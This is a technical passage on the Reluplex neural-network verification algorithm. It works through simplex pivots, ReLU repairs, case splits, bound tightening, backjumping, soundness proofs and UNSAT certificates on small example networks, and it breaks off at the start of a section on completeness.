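To lower a₁, simplex can raise x or lower x₁ᵇ. The input x is at 0 and may go up to 1, and x₁ᵇ has no lower bound, so slack⁻(a₁) contains both. Step 5 uses x. Solving the first row for x and substituting the result into the second gives

x = x₁ᵇ − a₁
a₂ = x₁ᵇ + x₂ᵇ − a₁.

Step 6 lowers a₁ to 0, which raises x to 0.5, well within its range. It also raises a₂ to 0.5. The second neuron should receive −x, or −0.5, but x₂ᵇ is still 0.

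In the new row of a₂, both x₁ᵇ and x₂ᵇ have the coefficient 1 and no lower bound, so slack⁻(a₂) contains both of them. It does not contain a₁, which would have to increase and is at its upper bound. Step 7 pivots a₂ with x₂ᵇ:

x₂ᵇ = −x₁ᵇ + a₁ + a₂.

Step 8 lowers a₂ to 0 and x₂ᵇ to −0.5. The second ReLU still holds, because max(0, −0.5) is 0 and x₂ᶠ has been 0 all along. With every bound and both ReLUs satisfied, ReluSuccess returns SAT. The final tableau is

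x = x₁ᵇ − a₁
x₂ᵇ = −x₁ᵇ + a₁ + a₂
x₁ᶠ = −x₂ᶠ + y − a₃.

One can check the answer without Reluplex by running the input through the network. An input of 0.5 gives the hidden neurons weighted sums of 0.5 and −0.5. The ReLUs turn these into 0.5 and 0, which add up to 0.5, within the required range. These values match the last line of the table.

The updates trace a path backward through the network, from the output to the input. An output of 0.5 requires a hidden neuron to output 0.5, so its weighted sum must be 0.5, and so must the network's input. The run then moves forward, using this input to compute the second neuron's value.

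### Where the rules left a choice

Each of the three pivots had two candidates, and the published run uses the helpful one every time. At step 2, choosing x₂ᶠ would have raised the output of the second neuron, which has to be 0 for every input in the range. At step 5, choosing x₁ᵇ would have reset it to 0 and broken the ReLU that step 4 had just repaired. At step 7, choosing x₁ᵇ would have lowered both x₁ᵇ and x to 0, restoring the values after step 3.

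Whether Bland's rule makes these choices depends on the order of the variables. If they are in the order of the table of bounds, the rule selects x₁ᶠ at step 2 and x at step 5, as Katz and colleagues do, but at step 7 it selects x₁ᵇ instead of x₂ᵇ. Moving x₂ᵇ ahead of x₁ᵇ in the order reproduces their run. The rule's choice does not depend on whether a pivot will undo a ReLU repair.

### The same weights without ReLUs

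Before he introduces Reluplex in the slides, Katz puts the same query to a network with the same weights and no activation functions. That network outputs x + (−x), which is always 0, so the query is UNSAT. Each hidden neuron needs only one variable. With h₁ and h₂ for the two neurons, the equations are

a₁ = −x + h₁
a₂ = x + h₂
a₃ = −h₁ − h₂ + y.

The run begins in the same way. Update raises y to 0.5, a pivot exchanges a₃ with h₁, and another update brings a₃ back to 0. This sets h₁ to 0.5. Since h₁ also occurs in the first equation, a₁ rises to 0.5 at once, with no ReLU repair in between. Simplex then exchanges a₁ with x and raises x to 0.5, which leaves a₂ at 0.5. Up to this point the values match those after step 6 of the Reluplex run, but the row of a₂ is different:

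a₂ = y − a₃ − a₁.

To lower a₂, simplex would have to lower y or raise a₃ or a₁. But y is at its lower bound and a₃ and a₁ are at their upper bounds, so slack⁻(a₂) is empty and the Failure rule returns UNSAT. This result also follows from the row itself, which reduces to y = 0 when all three auxiliary variables are 0.

The network with ReLUs has a second variable for each neuron, so step 8 can lower x₂ᵇ to −0.5 without affecting y, which depends on x₂ᶠ. In the linear network, h₂ is both the weighted sum and the value passed on, so lowering it by 0.5 also lowers the output by 0.5.

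### Absolute value, not identity

In the 2017 paper, Katz and colleagues say that the example network's output always equals its input, but this is true only for inputs of 0 or more. For an input of −1, the hidden neurons have weighted sums of −1 and 1, the ReLUs return 0 and 1, and the output is 1. The 2022 journal version limits the statement to non-negative inputs.

The slip does not affect the run, because the query allows only inputs from 0 to 1. It would matter for a query with −1 ≤ x ≤ 0 and the same condition on y. That query is SAT, for example at x = −0.5, but it would be UNSAT if the output always equalled the input.

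The two versions also define a network differently. The 2017 formula applies a ReLU to every layer after the input, including the output layer, while the 2022 version leaves the output layer linear. The example has no ReLU at its output in either version. Adding one would change nothing, because the output is the sum of two ReLU outputs and so is never negative.

### How much the example can show

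Katz and colleagues note that the run never splits on a ReLU. The first neuron ends up active and the second inactive, but the solver assumed neither phase. All the bounds end unchanged, and x₁ᵇ and x₂ᵇ can still take either sign. Only one ReLU constraint was ever violated, and one repair was enough.

Because x is at least 0, x₁ᵇ = x cannot be negative and x₂ᵇ = −x cannot be positive, so the phase of each neuron is fixed from the start. A solver that worked out these bounds first would have had no ReLU left to repair. But none of the eight steps uses the lower bound of x, so the same steps also solve the query with −1 ≤ x ≤ 1, where each neuron can be in either phase.

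The example's small size is a more serious limitation. It has three rows, needs three pivots, and never has more than one violation at a time. Katz and colleagues say a run on a large network can take millions of pivots.

The query is also satisfiable, so the solver only had to find one assignment that meets every constraint. If the input range were 0 ≤ x ≤ 0.4, the query would be UNSAT, because the output cannot exceed 0.4. The first three steps would be the same and would still satisfy every bound, with x at 0 and x₁ᶠ at 0.5. The linear relaxation therefore has a solution, so the solver cannot reach UNSAT through repairs alone.

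## Why repair can go on for ever, and how a case split ends it

On the query with 0 ≤ x ≤ 0.4, a solver that never splits cannot stop. Neither ReluSuccess nor Failure ever applies, and as long as a pair is broken, the solver can always perform another pivot or update. According to Albarghouthi, such a run usually alternates between two steps: simplex satisfies every bound but violates a ReLU, then repairing that ReLU violates a bound. A case split ends the alternation because it adds linear constraints, which repairs never do.

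### A loop with one neuron

A query with a single neuron is enough to illustrate this. Let the neuron's weighted sum be the input itself, so that xᵇ is also the input, and ask whether the output xᶠ can equal 1 + ½xᵇ for some input between −1 and 1. The tableau has one row,

a = xᶠ − ½xᵇ,

where both bounds of a are 1 and xᶠ has its usual lower bound of 0. In the active phase xᶠ = xᵇ, so the condition requires xᵇ = 2. In the inactive phase xᶠ = 0, so it requires xᵇ = −2. Both values are outside the range, and the query is UNSAT.

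| Step | xᵇ | xᶠ | a | Still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | a too small |
| Pivot₁ on a and xᶠ, then Update a | 0 | 1 | 1 | the ReLU |
| Update_b | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | the ReLU |
| Update_b | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1 | the ReLU, and xᵇ too large |
| Update xᵇ | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | the ReLU |

The pivot turns the row into xᶠ = a + ½xᵇ, so xᶠ moves whenever xᵇ does. The first Update_b therefore fails as it did in the earlier query with one ReLU pair. The second Update_b raises xᵇ to 1.5, above its upper bound, and simplex moves it back to 1. The last line of the table is then identical to the third, including the tableau and the bounds. A solver that bases its choices only on these data will repeat the last two steps for ever.

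Other repairs also fail. If PivotForRelu exchanges xᶠ with a, Update_f can set xᶠ to 0, which also sets a to 0 and returns the run to its starting point. If PivotForRelu exchanges xᶠ with xᵇ, Update_f sets xᵇ to −2. That step solved the earlier query, where xᵇ had no bounds. Here, simplex must then raise xᵇ to −1, which raises xᶠ to 0.5 and leaves the ReLU constraint violated.

Bland's rule guarantees only that each round of bound repairs ends, so it does not prevent the loop above. Each round in that loop ends after one update, and the next ReLU repair starts another round.

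The same thing happens in ordinary layered networks. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2020) traces the first steps of Reluplex on a network with two inputs between −2 and 2, two hidden neurons and the output −|x₁ + x₂|. Reluplex searches for an output of −5 or less, although the lowest possible output is −4. Simplex first sets the hidden neurons' outputs to 1 and 4 while both inputs are still 0. Reluplex repairs the second neuron by setting its weighted sum to 4, and simplex then moves both inputs to −2 to match. The first neuron now has a weighted sum of −4 but still outputs 1 instead of 0.

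Their trace stops there, but we can continue it. Setting the first neuron's output to 0 repairs its ReLU and raises the network's output to −4, which is too high. If simplex then lowers the network's output by raising the same neuron's output to 1, the values return to what they were before the repair.

### A solution that repair never reaches

Repair can also fail to end when a solution exists. If the upper bound of xᵇ in the one-neuron query is 3 instead of 1, then xᵇ = xᶠ = 2 satisfies every constraint and the query is SAT. The run starts as before, and Update_b then produces these values:

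| Repairs so far | xᵇ | xᶠ | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 1.875 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 1.875 | 1.9375 | 0.0625 |
| 5 | 1.9375 | 1.96875 | 0.03125 |

After n repairs, xᵇ is 2 − 2/2ⁿ and xᶠ is 2 − 1/2ⁿ, so in exact arithmetic neither ever reaches 2. All bounds continue to hold, so simplex has no bound violation to fix. No assignment occurs twice, so checking for repeated assignments would detect the first loop but not this one.

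Update_f moves the assignment farther from the solution. If xᵇ is basic, its row is xᵇ = 2xᶠ − 2a. Starting from xᵇ = 1 and xᶠ = 1.5, Update_f lowers xᶠ to 1, which lowers xᵇ to 0 and doubles its distance from the solution.

The solution is the point where the line xᶠ = 1 + ½xᵇ crosses the line xᶠ = xᵇ. The tableau contains only the first equation. Simplex can fix a bound violation by moving the variable to its bound, but no bound lies at the crossing point. To solve for that point directly, the solver must add the equation xᶠ = xᵇ, which it can do only by assuming that the neuron is active.

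### What a split adds

ReluSplit replaces the current problem with two, one for each phase of a chosen ReLU. *Parallelization Techniques for Verifying Neural Networks* (Wu, Ozdemir and colleagues, 2020) describes a repair as a soft correction and a split as the addition of hard constraints. The 2022 journal version of Reluplex gives these constraints as follows:

| Case | Change to the bounds | Change to the tableau |
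|---|---|---|
| Inactive | The upper bounds of xᵇ and xᶠ become 0 | None |
| Active | The lower bound of xᵇ becomes 0 | A new row b = xᶠ − xᵇ, with both bounds of b at 0 |

A bound that is already tighter stays as it is. In the inactive case, the rule also raises the lower bound of xᶠ to 0 if it was negative, so xᶠ must be 0. The two cases cover every solution, because xᵇ is either at most 0 or at least 0. Both cases include xᵇ = 0, but this overlap is harmless.

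The 2022 version adds the row with an operation called addEq. The new variable b is basic, so its row may contain only non-basic variables. If xᶠ or xᵇ is basic, addEq replaces it with the right-hand side of its row. The starting value of b is the current difference between xᶠ and xᵇ, so the assignment satisfies the new equation immediately. If the two values differ, b violates its bounds, so the ReLU violation is now a bound violation, which simplex can repair.

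After the split, the pair satisfies the ReLU constraint whenever all bounds hold. In the inactive case, xᶠ is 0 and xᵇ is at most 0. In the active case, b = 0 makes xᶠ equal to xᵇ, which is at least 0. The 2017 version of ReluSplit changes only the bounds of xᵇ. It does not add an equation, and this omission affects the argument for termination.

### Both cases of both queries

In the first query, where xᵇ is at most 1, five uses of Update_b and the bound corrections that follow leave xᵇ at 1 and xᶠ at 1.5. The row is still xᶠ = a + ½xᵇ. Splitting at this point gives the following results.

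In the inactive case, xᵇ must lie between −1 and 0 and xᶠ must be 0. Update lowers xᵇ to 0, which brings xᶠ down to 1, still too large. Pivot₂ exchanges xᶠ with xᵇ and gives

xᵇ = 2xᶠ − 2a.

Lowering xᶠ to 0 now puts xᵇ at −2, below its lower bound. To raise xᵇ, simplex would have to raise xᶠ or lower a, but both are fixed, so the Failure rule returns UNSAT for this case.

In the active case, addEq starts from b = xᶠ − xᵇ and substitutes the row of xᶠ:

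b = a − ½xᵇ.

The value of b is 0.5 and must fall to 0. Raising xᵇ or lowering a would do this, but xᵇ is at its upper bound and a is fixed. The Failure rule applies immediately, so both cases are UNSAT, and therefore the query is UNSAT.

In the second query, where xᵇ can go up to 3, the inactive case fails in the same way, because the lower bound of xᵇ is still −1. In the active case b is only 0.03125 after five repairs, and this time xᵇ has room to increase. Pivot₂ exchanges b with xᵇ:

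xᵇ = 2a − 2b
xᶠ = 2a − b

Update sets b to 0, both xᵇ and xᶠ become exactly 2, and ReluSuccess returns SAT. If the solver takes the active case first, it never has to examine the inactive one.

The five repairs did not contribute to either answer. If the solver had split as soon as the ReLU constraint was violated in the second query, b would have started at 1 instead of 0.03125, and the same pivot and update would have solved the active case.

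### When to split

There is no way to tell in advance that the next repair will fail, so the solver needs a rule for when to stop repairing. The 2017 implementation by Katz and colleagues keeps a count for each ReLU pair and splits on the pair when its count reaches 5. Every use of Update_b, Update_f or PivotForRelu on the pair adds one, so a repair that needs a pivot first adds two. Simplex steps do not count, even when they undo a repair.

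The pivots have to count because a solver could otherwise exchange the same two variables back and forth for ever without the count rising.

Reluplex terminates with any finite threshold, provided its simplex strategy also always terminates, as it does with Bland's rule. The solver can repair each pair only a limited number of times before a split makes the pair's ReLU constraint linear, and a network has finitely many pairs. A threshold of five million would guarantee termination as well as a threshold of 5, but in the first one-neuron query the solver would repeat the loop almost five million times before splitting.

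Wasted repairs take a lot of computation on a large network. The tableau for the ACAS Xu query about "clear of conflict" has about 190,000 coefficients, and a single pivot may change most of them. A repair can require one pivot to make the variable non-basic and several more to restore the bounds that the repair violates. If the pair cannot hold unless a phase changes elsewhere in the network, all these pivots are wasted.

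At a threshold of zero, the solver splits on every broken ReLU without trying to repair it. This is still lazier than splitting on all ReLUs at the outset, because the solver never splits on a pair that doesn't break. But it also splits on ReLUs that a few updates would have repaired. In the run on the |x| network, one Update_b on the first neuron was enough. With a threshold of zero and no bound tightening, the solver would have split on that neuron instead. If it had tried the inactive case first, simplex would have set the second neuron's output to 0.5 while its weighted sum was 0. That would have broken the second ReLU and caused another split, and both of its cases would have failed before the solver returned to the first neuron's active case and found the solution.

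With a moderate threshold, easy repairs can succeed without a split. Katz and colleagues therefore expect to split mostly on "problematic" pairs, those that repeated repairs fail to fix. They chose a threshold of 5 by experiment but publish no comparison with other values, so it is hard to tell how much the choice matters.

Bunel and colleagues interpret the count as a branching heuristic. In their account, Reluplex is a form of branch and bound, a general method that divides a problem into subproblems and discards those that a relaxation shows cannot contain a solution. Reluplex chooses where to divide next by picking the ReLU it has repaired most often. The solver already has the count, but it is only indirect evidence of which split would help most. A pair may be violated repeatedly because simplex keeps changing one of its variables to satisfy a constraint elsewhere, in which case splitting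 on a different neuron could settle more. In their experiments, a heuristic that estimates how much each possible split would improve the bound on the network's output selected ReLUs much more successfully.

The best threshold also depends on the rest of the solver. Wu and colleagues worked with Marabou, which began as a new implementation of Reluplex, and searched over several parameters on a small set of benchmarks. They kept a threshold of 20 for networks with more than ten inputs. (They attribute this value to the 2017 paper, which gives 5.) For networks with ten or fewer inputs, they reduced the threshold to 1 and turned on symbolic bound tightening, which expresses each neuron's bounds as linear formulas in the network's inputs. Better bounds make each split more informative, which favours splitting early. But because they changed both settings together, their results do not isolate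 the effect of the threshold.

Wu and colleagues also compared Marabou with Neurify, a verifier that splits eagerly. With a one-hour limit per query, their best version of Marabou solved 574 of 680 queries and Neurify solved 533. Neurify solved some queries very quickly but very few after the first 1,500 seconds. They suggest this is because eager splitting makes the number of subproblems grow too fast. But on the UNSAT queries for ACAS Xu, Neurify solved 133 in 1,438 seconds, while Marabou solved 131 in 53,717 seconds. These figures are weak evidence about lazy splitting because the two tools compute bounds differently, and this version of Marabou also divided hard queries into parts and solved them on eight cores.

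### Fixing a phase without a split

Some ReLUs need neither a repair nor a split, because the bounds already determine their phase. Reluplex finds such cases by bound tightening, which uses a tableau row to derive narrower bounds for its basic variable. For a basic variable xᵢ, the row implies

xᵢ ≥ Σ Tᵢⱼ·l(xⱼ) + Σ Tᵢⱼ·u(xⱼ),

where the first sum runs over the non-basic variables with positive coefficients and the second over those with negative coefficients. Exchanging l and u gives an upper bound. If the result is narrower than the current bound, it replaces it. The current assignment plays no part in this, so the new bound is valid even in the middle of a failed series of repairs.

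A neuron must be active if the lower bound of xᵇ or xᶠ becomes positive, and inactive if the upper bound of xᵇ becomes negative. The solver can then add the constraints for that phase, as it would after a split, without having to examine the other phase.

Both one-neuron queries are of this kind. After the first pivot the row is xᶠ = a + ½xᵇ. Since a is 1 and xᵇ is at least −1, xᶠ is at least 0.5, so the neuron is active. The solver can therefore add the row b = a − ½xᵇ without a split. In the first query xᵇ is at most 1, so b is at least 0.5, which contradicts its upper bound of 0, and the query is UNSAT. In the second query the bounds allow b = 0, and simplex finds xᵇ = xᶠ = 2.

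The 2017 implementation would find this immediately, because it tightens the bounds of the entering variable after every pivot, and here that variable is xᶠ. The two loops therefore show what the repair rules do on their own, and the full solver would exit both.

Bound tightening also settles the two-neuron query of Bunel and colleagues if the solver can pass an upper bound from xᵇ to xᶠ. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (2024) lists this step among eight rules that Marabou uses to derive bounds from ReLU constraints. Each weighted sum in the query's network is at most 4, so each hidden neuron outputs at most 4. The two outputs must add up to at least 5, so each is at least 1 and both neurons are active. But their weighted sums are x₁ + x₂ and −(x₁ + x₂), which cannot both be positive, so the query is UNSAT.

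In larger networks, tightening alone often leaves many phases open. The formula uses the least favourable value of every variable in the row at once, even if the network makes this combination impossible. The resulting bounds are too loose, and the looseness accumulates from layer to layer, so many neurons end up with ranges that include both signs. A split narrows the bounds of one pair, which can determine the phases of other neurons. On the ACAS Xu networks, Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough to eliminate all the others.

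Tightening takes time too, and ordinary simplex solvers use it sparingly. Katz and colleagues consider it worthwhile in Reluplex because each ReLU it fixes as active or inactive may avoid a split. Still, their implementation tightens the bounds for all rows only once every few thousand pivots.

### Backtracking and backjumping

After a split, the solver works on one case and keeps the other for later. If the first case is SAT, so is the whole query, and the search ends. If it is UNSAT, the solver backtracks by removing that case's constraints and all bounds derived from them, then tries the other case. If both cases are UNSAT, so is the problem the solver split, and it returns to the previous split.

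Restoring bounds is cheap, as in Dutertre and de Moura's simplex solver. Adding and removing rows is not. According to *Marabou 2.0*, a new equation forces the solver to recompute the tableau from scratch, and Marabou used to save the entire tableau at every split so that it could restore it later. The current version avoids both by giving each ReLU an auxiliary variable and the equation

xᶠ = xᵇ + x_aux

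before the search begins. The auxiliary variable is the b of addEq under another name, except that at first it only has a lower bound of 0. Setting its upper bound to 0 gives the active case, and setting the upper bound of xᶠ to 0 gives the inactive case. A split therefore changes only bounds, and backtracking only restores them. This cut the running time of Marabou's simplex engine by more than half and greatly reduced its memory use.

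The variable x_aux also makes it simpler to fix a neuron's phase. One of the eight rules in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* sets the upper bound of x_aux to 0 when xᶠ has a positive lower bound, which makes the neuron active. Another sets the upper bound of xᶠ to 0 when x_aux has a positive lower bound, which makes the neuron inactive.

Sometimes the solver can undo several splits at once. Bound tightening may give a variable a lower bound that exceeds its upper bound, which proves that the current case has no solution. Katz and colleagues give the example of a solver that finds such a contradiction after eight nested splits, although it already followed from the fifth. The other cases of splits 6, 7 and 8 would fail for the same reason, so the solver can discard all three splits and go directly to the other case of split 5. Without this step, known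 as backjumping, it would first examine those remaining cases and might split further within them before finding the same contradiction again.

To jump back safely, the solver must identify the splits that a contradiction depends on, which are those that set the bounds used in it. Suppose the first one-neuron query is part of a larger query. The solver makes the neuron's pair active at split 5 but checks the row b = a − ½xᵇ only after three more splits on unrelated neurons. The contradiction uses the bounds of a and the upper bound of xᵇ, which belong to the original query, and the bounds of b, which come from split 5. It uses no bounds from splits 6 to 8, so the solver can skip them. If one of those splits had lowered the upper bound of xᵇ from 3 to 1, the contradiction would depend on that split too, and the solver could not jump past it.

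## Why the answers SAT and UNSAT are correct in exact arithmetic

Katz and colleagues proved that if Reluplex returns SAT, the query has a solution, and that if it returns UNSAT, there is none. This holds even though the solver discards cases without examining them when it jumps back over several splits, and works with values that no network could produce while it repairs ReLUs. The proof assumes exact arithmetic, whereas their implementation rounds its numbers. The 2022 journal version changed the split rule and revised the proof to match. The revised proof has three lemmas, which show how each rule affects the equations, the bounds and the solutions.

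### Derivation trees

Katz and colleagues describe a run of Reluplex as a derivation tree, because the ReluSplit rule turns one configuration into two. The root is the starting configuration, and a node's children are the results of applying one rule to it. Every rule except ReluSplit gives a node one child. A child is either another configuration or one of the answers SAT and UNSAT, to which no rule applies. We call a leaf live if it is still a configuration.

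A derivation is a sequence of such trees that starts with the root alone and adds one rule application at each step. A derivation is a witness if its last tree has at least one SAT leaf, and a refutation if every leaf of its last tree is UNSAT. Reluplex is sound if every query with a witness has a solution and every query with a refutation has none. Soundness does not guarantee an answer, since a sound solver could repair the same neuron forever and produce neither a witness nor a refutation.

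The 2022 rules can reach UNSAT in two ways, Failure₁ and Failure₂. Failure₁ is the Failure rule of the 2017 paper. Failure₂ applies when a variable's lower bound exceeds its upper bound. The 2017 paper also describes this contradiction but has no separate rule for it.

### A refutation with three leaves

Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, give an example that is small enough to check by hand. The network has two inputs, z₁ and z₂, and two hidden neurons, one after the other:

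x₁ᵇ = z₁ − z₂
x₂ᵇ = −2x₁ᶠ
y = x₂ᶠ

In this query, the output must be between 0.25 and 0.5, with z₁ between 2 and 3 and z₂ between −1 and 1. The query is UNSAT because x₁ᶠ is never negative, so x₂ᵇ is never positive and the output is always 0. Isac and colleagues split on the first neuron and then, in its active case, on the second.

| Leaf | Bound from the splits | What contradicts it |
|---|---|---|
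| First neuron inactive | x₁ᵇ ≤ 0 | x₁ᵇ = z₁ − z₂ ≥ 2 − 1 = 1 |
| First active, second inactive | x₂ᶠ ≤ 0 | x₂ᶠ = y ≥ 0.25 |
| Both active | x₂ᵇ ≥ 0 | x₂ᵇ = −2x₁ᶠ = −2x₁ᵇ = −2(z₁ − z₂) ≤ −2 |

(Isac and colleagues also limit x₁ᵇ to at most 0.5. That bound would make the linear relaxation unsatisfiable before any split, but none of the three contradictions needs it.)

A smaller refutation splits only on the second neuron. In the inactive case x₂ᶠ is 0, which is less than 0.25. In the active case x₂ᶠ equals x₂ᵇ, which is −2x₁ᶠ and therefore at most 0. Since one query can have many refutations, the proof of soundness must hold for any order of splits and repairs.

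### Why SAT is correct

Let T₀, l₀, u₀ and R₀ be the tableau, the bounds and the set of ReLU pairs at the root. T, l, u and R denote the same objects at any later configuration in the tree, and α denotes the assignment there.

Lemma 1 is about the equations. It has two parts: α always satisfies T, and every assignment that satisfies T also satisfies T₀. Both hold at the root, where T is T₀ and α sets every variable to 0. Each rule then preserves them:

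- A pivot or an update keeps the equations satisfied, as in simplex, and does not change which assignments satisfy them.
- Bound tightening and the inactive case of a split change neither T nor α.
- The active case of a split adds the row b = xᶠ − xᵇ, and b starts at a value that satisfies it. An assignment that satisfies the longer tableau also satisfies the rows that were there before.

The converse of the second part can fail after a split, because an assignment that satisfies T₀ may give b a value other than xᶠ − xᵇ. In the 2017 version, a split adds no row, so the two tableaus have the same solutions.

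According to Lemma 3, R always equals R₀, and no bound is ever looser than it was at the root. No rule changes R. Only bound tightening and splits change bounds, and both can only raise a lower bound or reduce an upper one.

Lemmas 1 and 3 imply the SAT half of soundness. Suppose ReluSuccess applies to some configuration. Then α is within the bounds l and u and satisfies every ReLU pair in R. By Lemma 3 it is also within the original bounds l₀ and u₀, and the pairs in R are the original pairs. By Lemma 1 it satisfies T and hence T₀. So α satisfies every constraint of the query.

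The splits made on the way to this configuration only added constraints, so a solution that satisfies them also solves the original problem. This holds even if other leaves are UNSAT or still live.

### Why UNSAT is correct

An UNSAT answer would be wrong if the solver had lost a solution. Suppose the query has a solution α*, which satisfies T₀, the bounds l₀ and u₀, and every ReLU constraint. The 2017 version of the lemma omits the ReLU condition. The solver has no access to α*; the proof uses it only to follow one solution through the tree while the current assignment α changes.

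Lemma 2 states that if α* satisfies the original problem, every tree has either a SAT leaf or a live leaf whose equations and bounds α* satisfies. This is true at the root by assumption. Suppose it is true of some tree and the solver applies one more rule. If the solver applies the rule to a different leaf, the live leaf that α* satisfies does not change. If the rule is ReluSuccess, the tree gains a SAT leaf. In the remaining cases, the solver applies another rule to that live leaf.

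Update, Update_b and Update_f change only the assignment α. Pivot₁, Pivot₂ and PivotForRelu replace the equations with equivalent ones. None of these rules changes a bound, so α* still satisfies the equations and bounds at the new leaf.

When Reluplex splits on a ReLU, at least one child admits α*, and both do if α*(xᵇ) = 0. If α*(xᵇ) ≤ 0, then α*(xᶠ) = 0 because α* satisfies the ReLU, so the inactive child admits α*. If α*(xᵇ) ≥ 0, then α*(xᶠ) = α*(xᵇ), so α* satisfies the active child's row with b = 0. We can set α*(b) = 0 because b occurs in no equation before the split.

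Bound tightening sets the lower bound of a basic variable xᵢ to the smallest value that the right-hand side of its row can take within the current bounds. Since α* satisfies the row and these bounds, α*(xᵢ) cannot be less than this value. The same argument applies to upper bounds.

The **Failure₂** rule applies only when a variable's lower bound is above its upper bound. This cannot happen, because α* gives every variable a value within its bounds.

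**Failure₁.** Suppose that a basic variable xᵢ is too small, so α(xᵢ) < l(xᵢ). Since α*(xᵢ) is at least l(xᵢ), it is greater than α(xᵢ). Both assignments satisfy the row of xᵢ, α* by assumption and α by Lemma 1. Subtracting one from the other gives

Σ Tᵢⱼ(α*(xⱼ) − α(xⱼ)) = α*(xᵢ) − α(xᵢ) > 0,

so at least one term of the sum is positive. If its coefficient Tᵢⱼ is positive, then α(xⱼ) < α*(xⱼ) ≤ u(xⱼ), and xⱼ has room to increase. If the coefficient is negative, then α(xⱼ) > α*(xⱼ) ≥ l(xⱼ), and xⱼ has room to decrease. Either way xⱼ belongs to slack⁺(xᵢ). The set is not empty, so Failure₁ does not apply. The argument for a variable that is too large is symmetrical.

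This proves Lemma 2, which implies the UNSAT half of soundness. If a query has a solution, every derivation tree for it has a leaf that is SAT or live. A query with a refutation, meaning a tree whose leaves are all UNSAT, therefore has no solution.

In the one-neuron query with xᵇ between −1 and 3, the solution α* is xᵇ = xᶠ = 2. The five repairs change α, but α* satisfies the row and the bounds throughout. After the split, α* remains a solution only in the active case, where simplex finds it.

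### What a bad repair can cost

The argument for updates holds whichever non-basic variable changes, however much it changes, and whether or not a ReLU was violated. A rule that set a non-basic variable to a random number would be just as sound, as long as it recomputed the basic variables. The premises of Update_b and Update_f make repairs useful to the search but aren't needed for correctness. A poor repair can therefore waste time, or keep the solver from ever answering, but it can't make an answer wrong, so two solvers that choose repairs differently can never return opposite answers to the same query.

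Recomputing the basic variables is essential, however, because Failure₁ relies on α satisfying the tableau. In the active case of the same one-neuron query, the new row is b = a − ½xᵇ, with a fixed at 1 and b required to be 0. When xᵇ is 1, b is 0.5. Suppose a faulty program raised xᵇ to its upper bound of 3 but left b at 0.5. Then b would seem too large, and lowering it would require raising xᵇ further, so Failure₁ would return UNSAT even though xᵇ = 2 is a solution. The correct value of b is −0.5, which is too small, so simplex would lower xᵇ and find the solution.

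The same proof covers two shortcuts. If bounds determine a neuron's phase, the solver can fix that phase without splitting, because the other case would fail immediately. For example, if xᵇ has a lower bound of 1, the inactive case would give it an upper bound of 0, and Failure₂ would apply. Backjumping is also safe because, if a contradiction doesn't depend on any split after the fifth, simplex could have returned UNSAT right after the fifth split.

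The 2022 calculus has no rules that pass a bound from one member of a ReLU pair to the other. Adding them requires one more case in the proof of Lemma 2, which is easy because α* satisfies xᶠ = max(0, xᵇ). *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) gives an example with the equation x₂ᵇ = −2x₁ᶠ. Since x₂ᵇ can be at most 0, x₂ᶠ must be 0, which establishes that the neuron is inactive without a split. In the query with two inputs, this contradicts x₂ᶠ ≥ 0.25 at the root, so a refutation needs only one leaf.

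### Checking an answer without the solver

As in the |x| example, anyone can check a SAT answer by running the input it gives through the network, without trusting the solver or the lemmas. An UNSAT answer covers every input, so checking it takes more than one evaluation.

An UNSAT answer is correct because every leaf of the search tree is contradictory and the two ReLU phases at each split cover all possibilities. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* that the contradiction in each UNSAT leaf comes from the linear part of the query alone. Isac and colleagues used this to make Marabou produce certificates for UNSAT. A certificate is a tree whose inner nodes are case splits and whose leaves each contain a short proof of a linear contradiction.

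For Failure₁, such a contradiction always exists. If xᵢ is too small and slack⁺(xᵢ) is empty, no other variable in its row can change within its bounds to increase xᵢ. The upper bound that the row implies for xᵢ is therefore at most α(xᵢ), which is less than l(xᵢ). So one bound tightening followed by Failure₂ can replace Failure₁.

The proof at a leaf is usually a list of weights, one for each equation. Farkas' lemma guarantees that suitable weights exist whenever a system of linear equations and bounds has no solution. In the leaf where both neurons are active, three equations matter:

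| Equation | Weight |
|---|---|
| z₁ − z₂ − x₁ᵇ = 0 | −2 |
| −x₂ᵇ − 2x₁ᶠ = 0 | 1 |
| x₁ᵇ − x₁ᶠ = 0 | −2 |

Multiplying each equation by its weight and adding them up gives

−2z₁ + 2z₂ − x₂ᵇ = 0.

Since z₁ ≥ 2, z₂ ≤ 1 and x₂ᵇ ≥ 0, the left-hand side is at most −4 + 2 − 0 = −2, so it cannot be 0. A checker needs only multiplication, addition and comparison to confirm this. In the leaf where only the first neuron is active, the certificate is just the variable x₂ᶠ, whose lower bound of 0.25 exceeds its upper bound of 0.

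Certificates can also include bounds that the solver derived from ReLU constraints. As *PICID* (2025) explains, such a bound is valid throughout the subtree below the node where the solver derived it. Further splits cannot invalidate it, because they only add constraints.

The certificate records no repairs. It omits updates, and the weights replace all the pivots that led to the contradictory row. A solver may have repaired a neuron five times before splitting on it, but the certificate records only the split.

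Still, a certificate can be very large because the tree may have exponentially many leaves. Isac and colleagues note that if every UNSAT query had a proof of polynomial size, then NP would equal coNP. Whether the two are equal is a major open problem.

The checker is a program and could contain errors. Desmartin and colleagues therefore wrote one in Imandra, a theorem prover that can compute with exact numbers, and proved that its test for leaves accepts only genuine contradictions. Certifying the whole program would also require proving that its bound tightenings are valid and that its splits cover every case. They proved several such facts and left full certification for later work.

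## Completeness, termination and a gap in the 2017 rules

A sound solver can still run forever without answering, so Katz and colleagues also claim completeness and termination. Completeness means that, for every query, some finite sequence of rule applications leads to a witness or a refutation. Termination means that the solver always reaches an answer with the search strategy it uses. A complete set of rules may still fail to terminate if the strategy applies them badly.

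The one-neuron query with xᵇ between −1 and 3 illustrates the difference. Repeated use of Update_b approaches the solution xᵇ = xᶠ = 2 but never reaches it. Yet the same rules allow a run that gets there with two pivots and two updates:

| Step | xᵇ | xᶠ | a | Still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | a too small |
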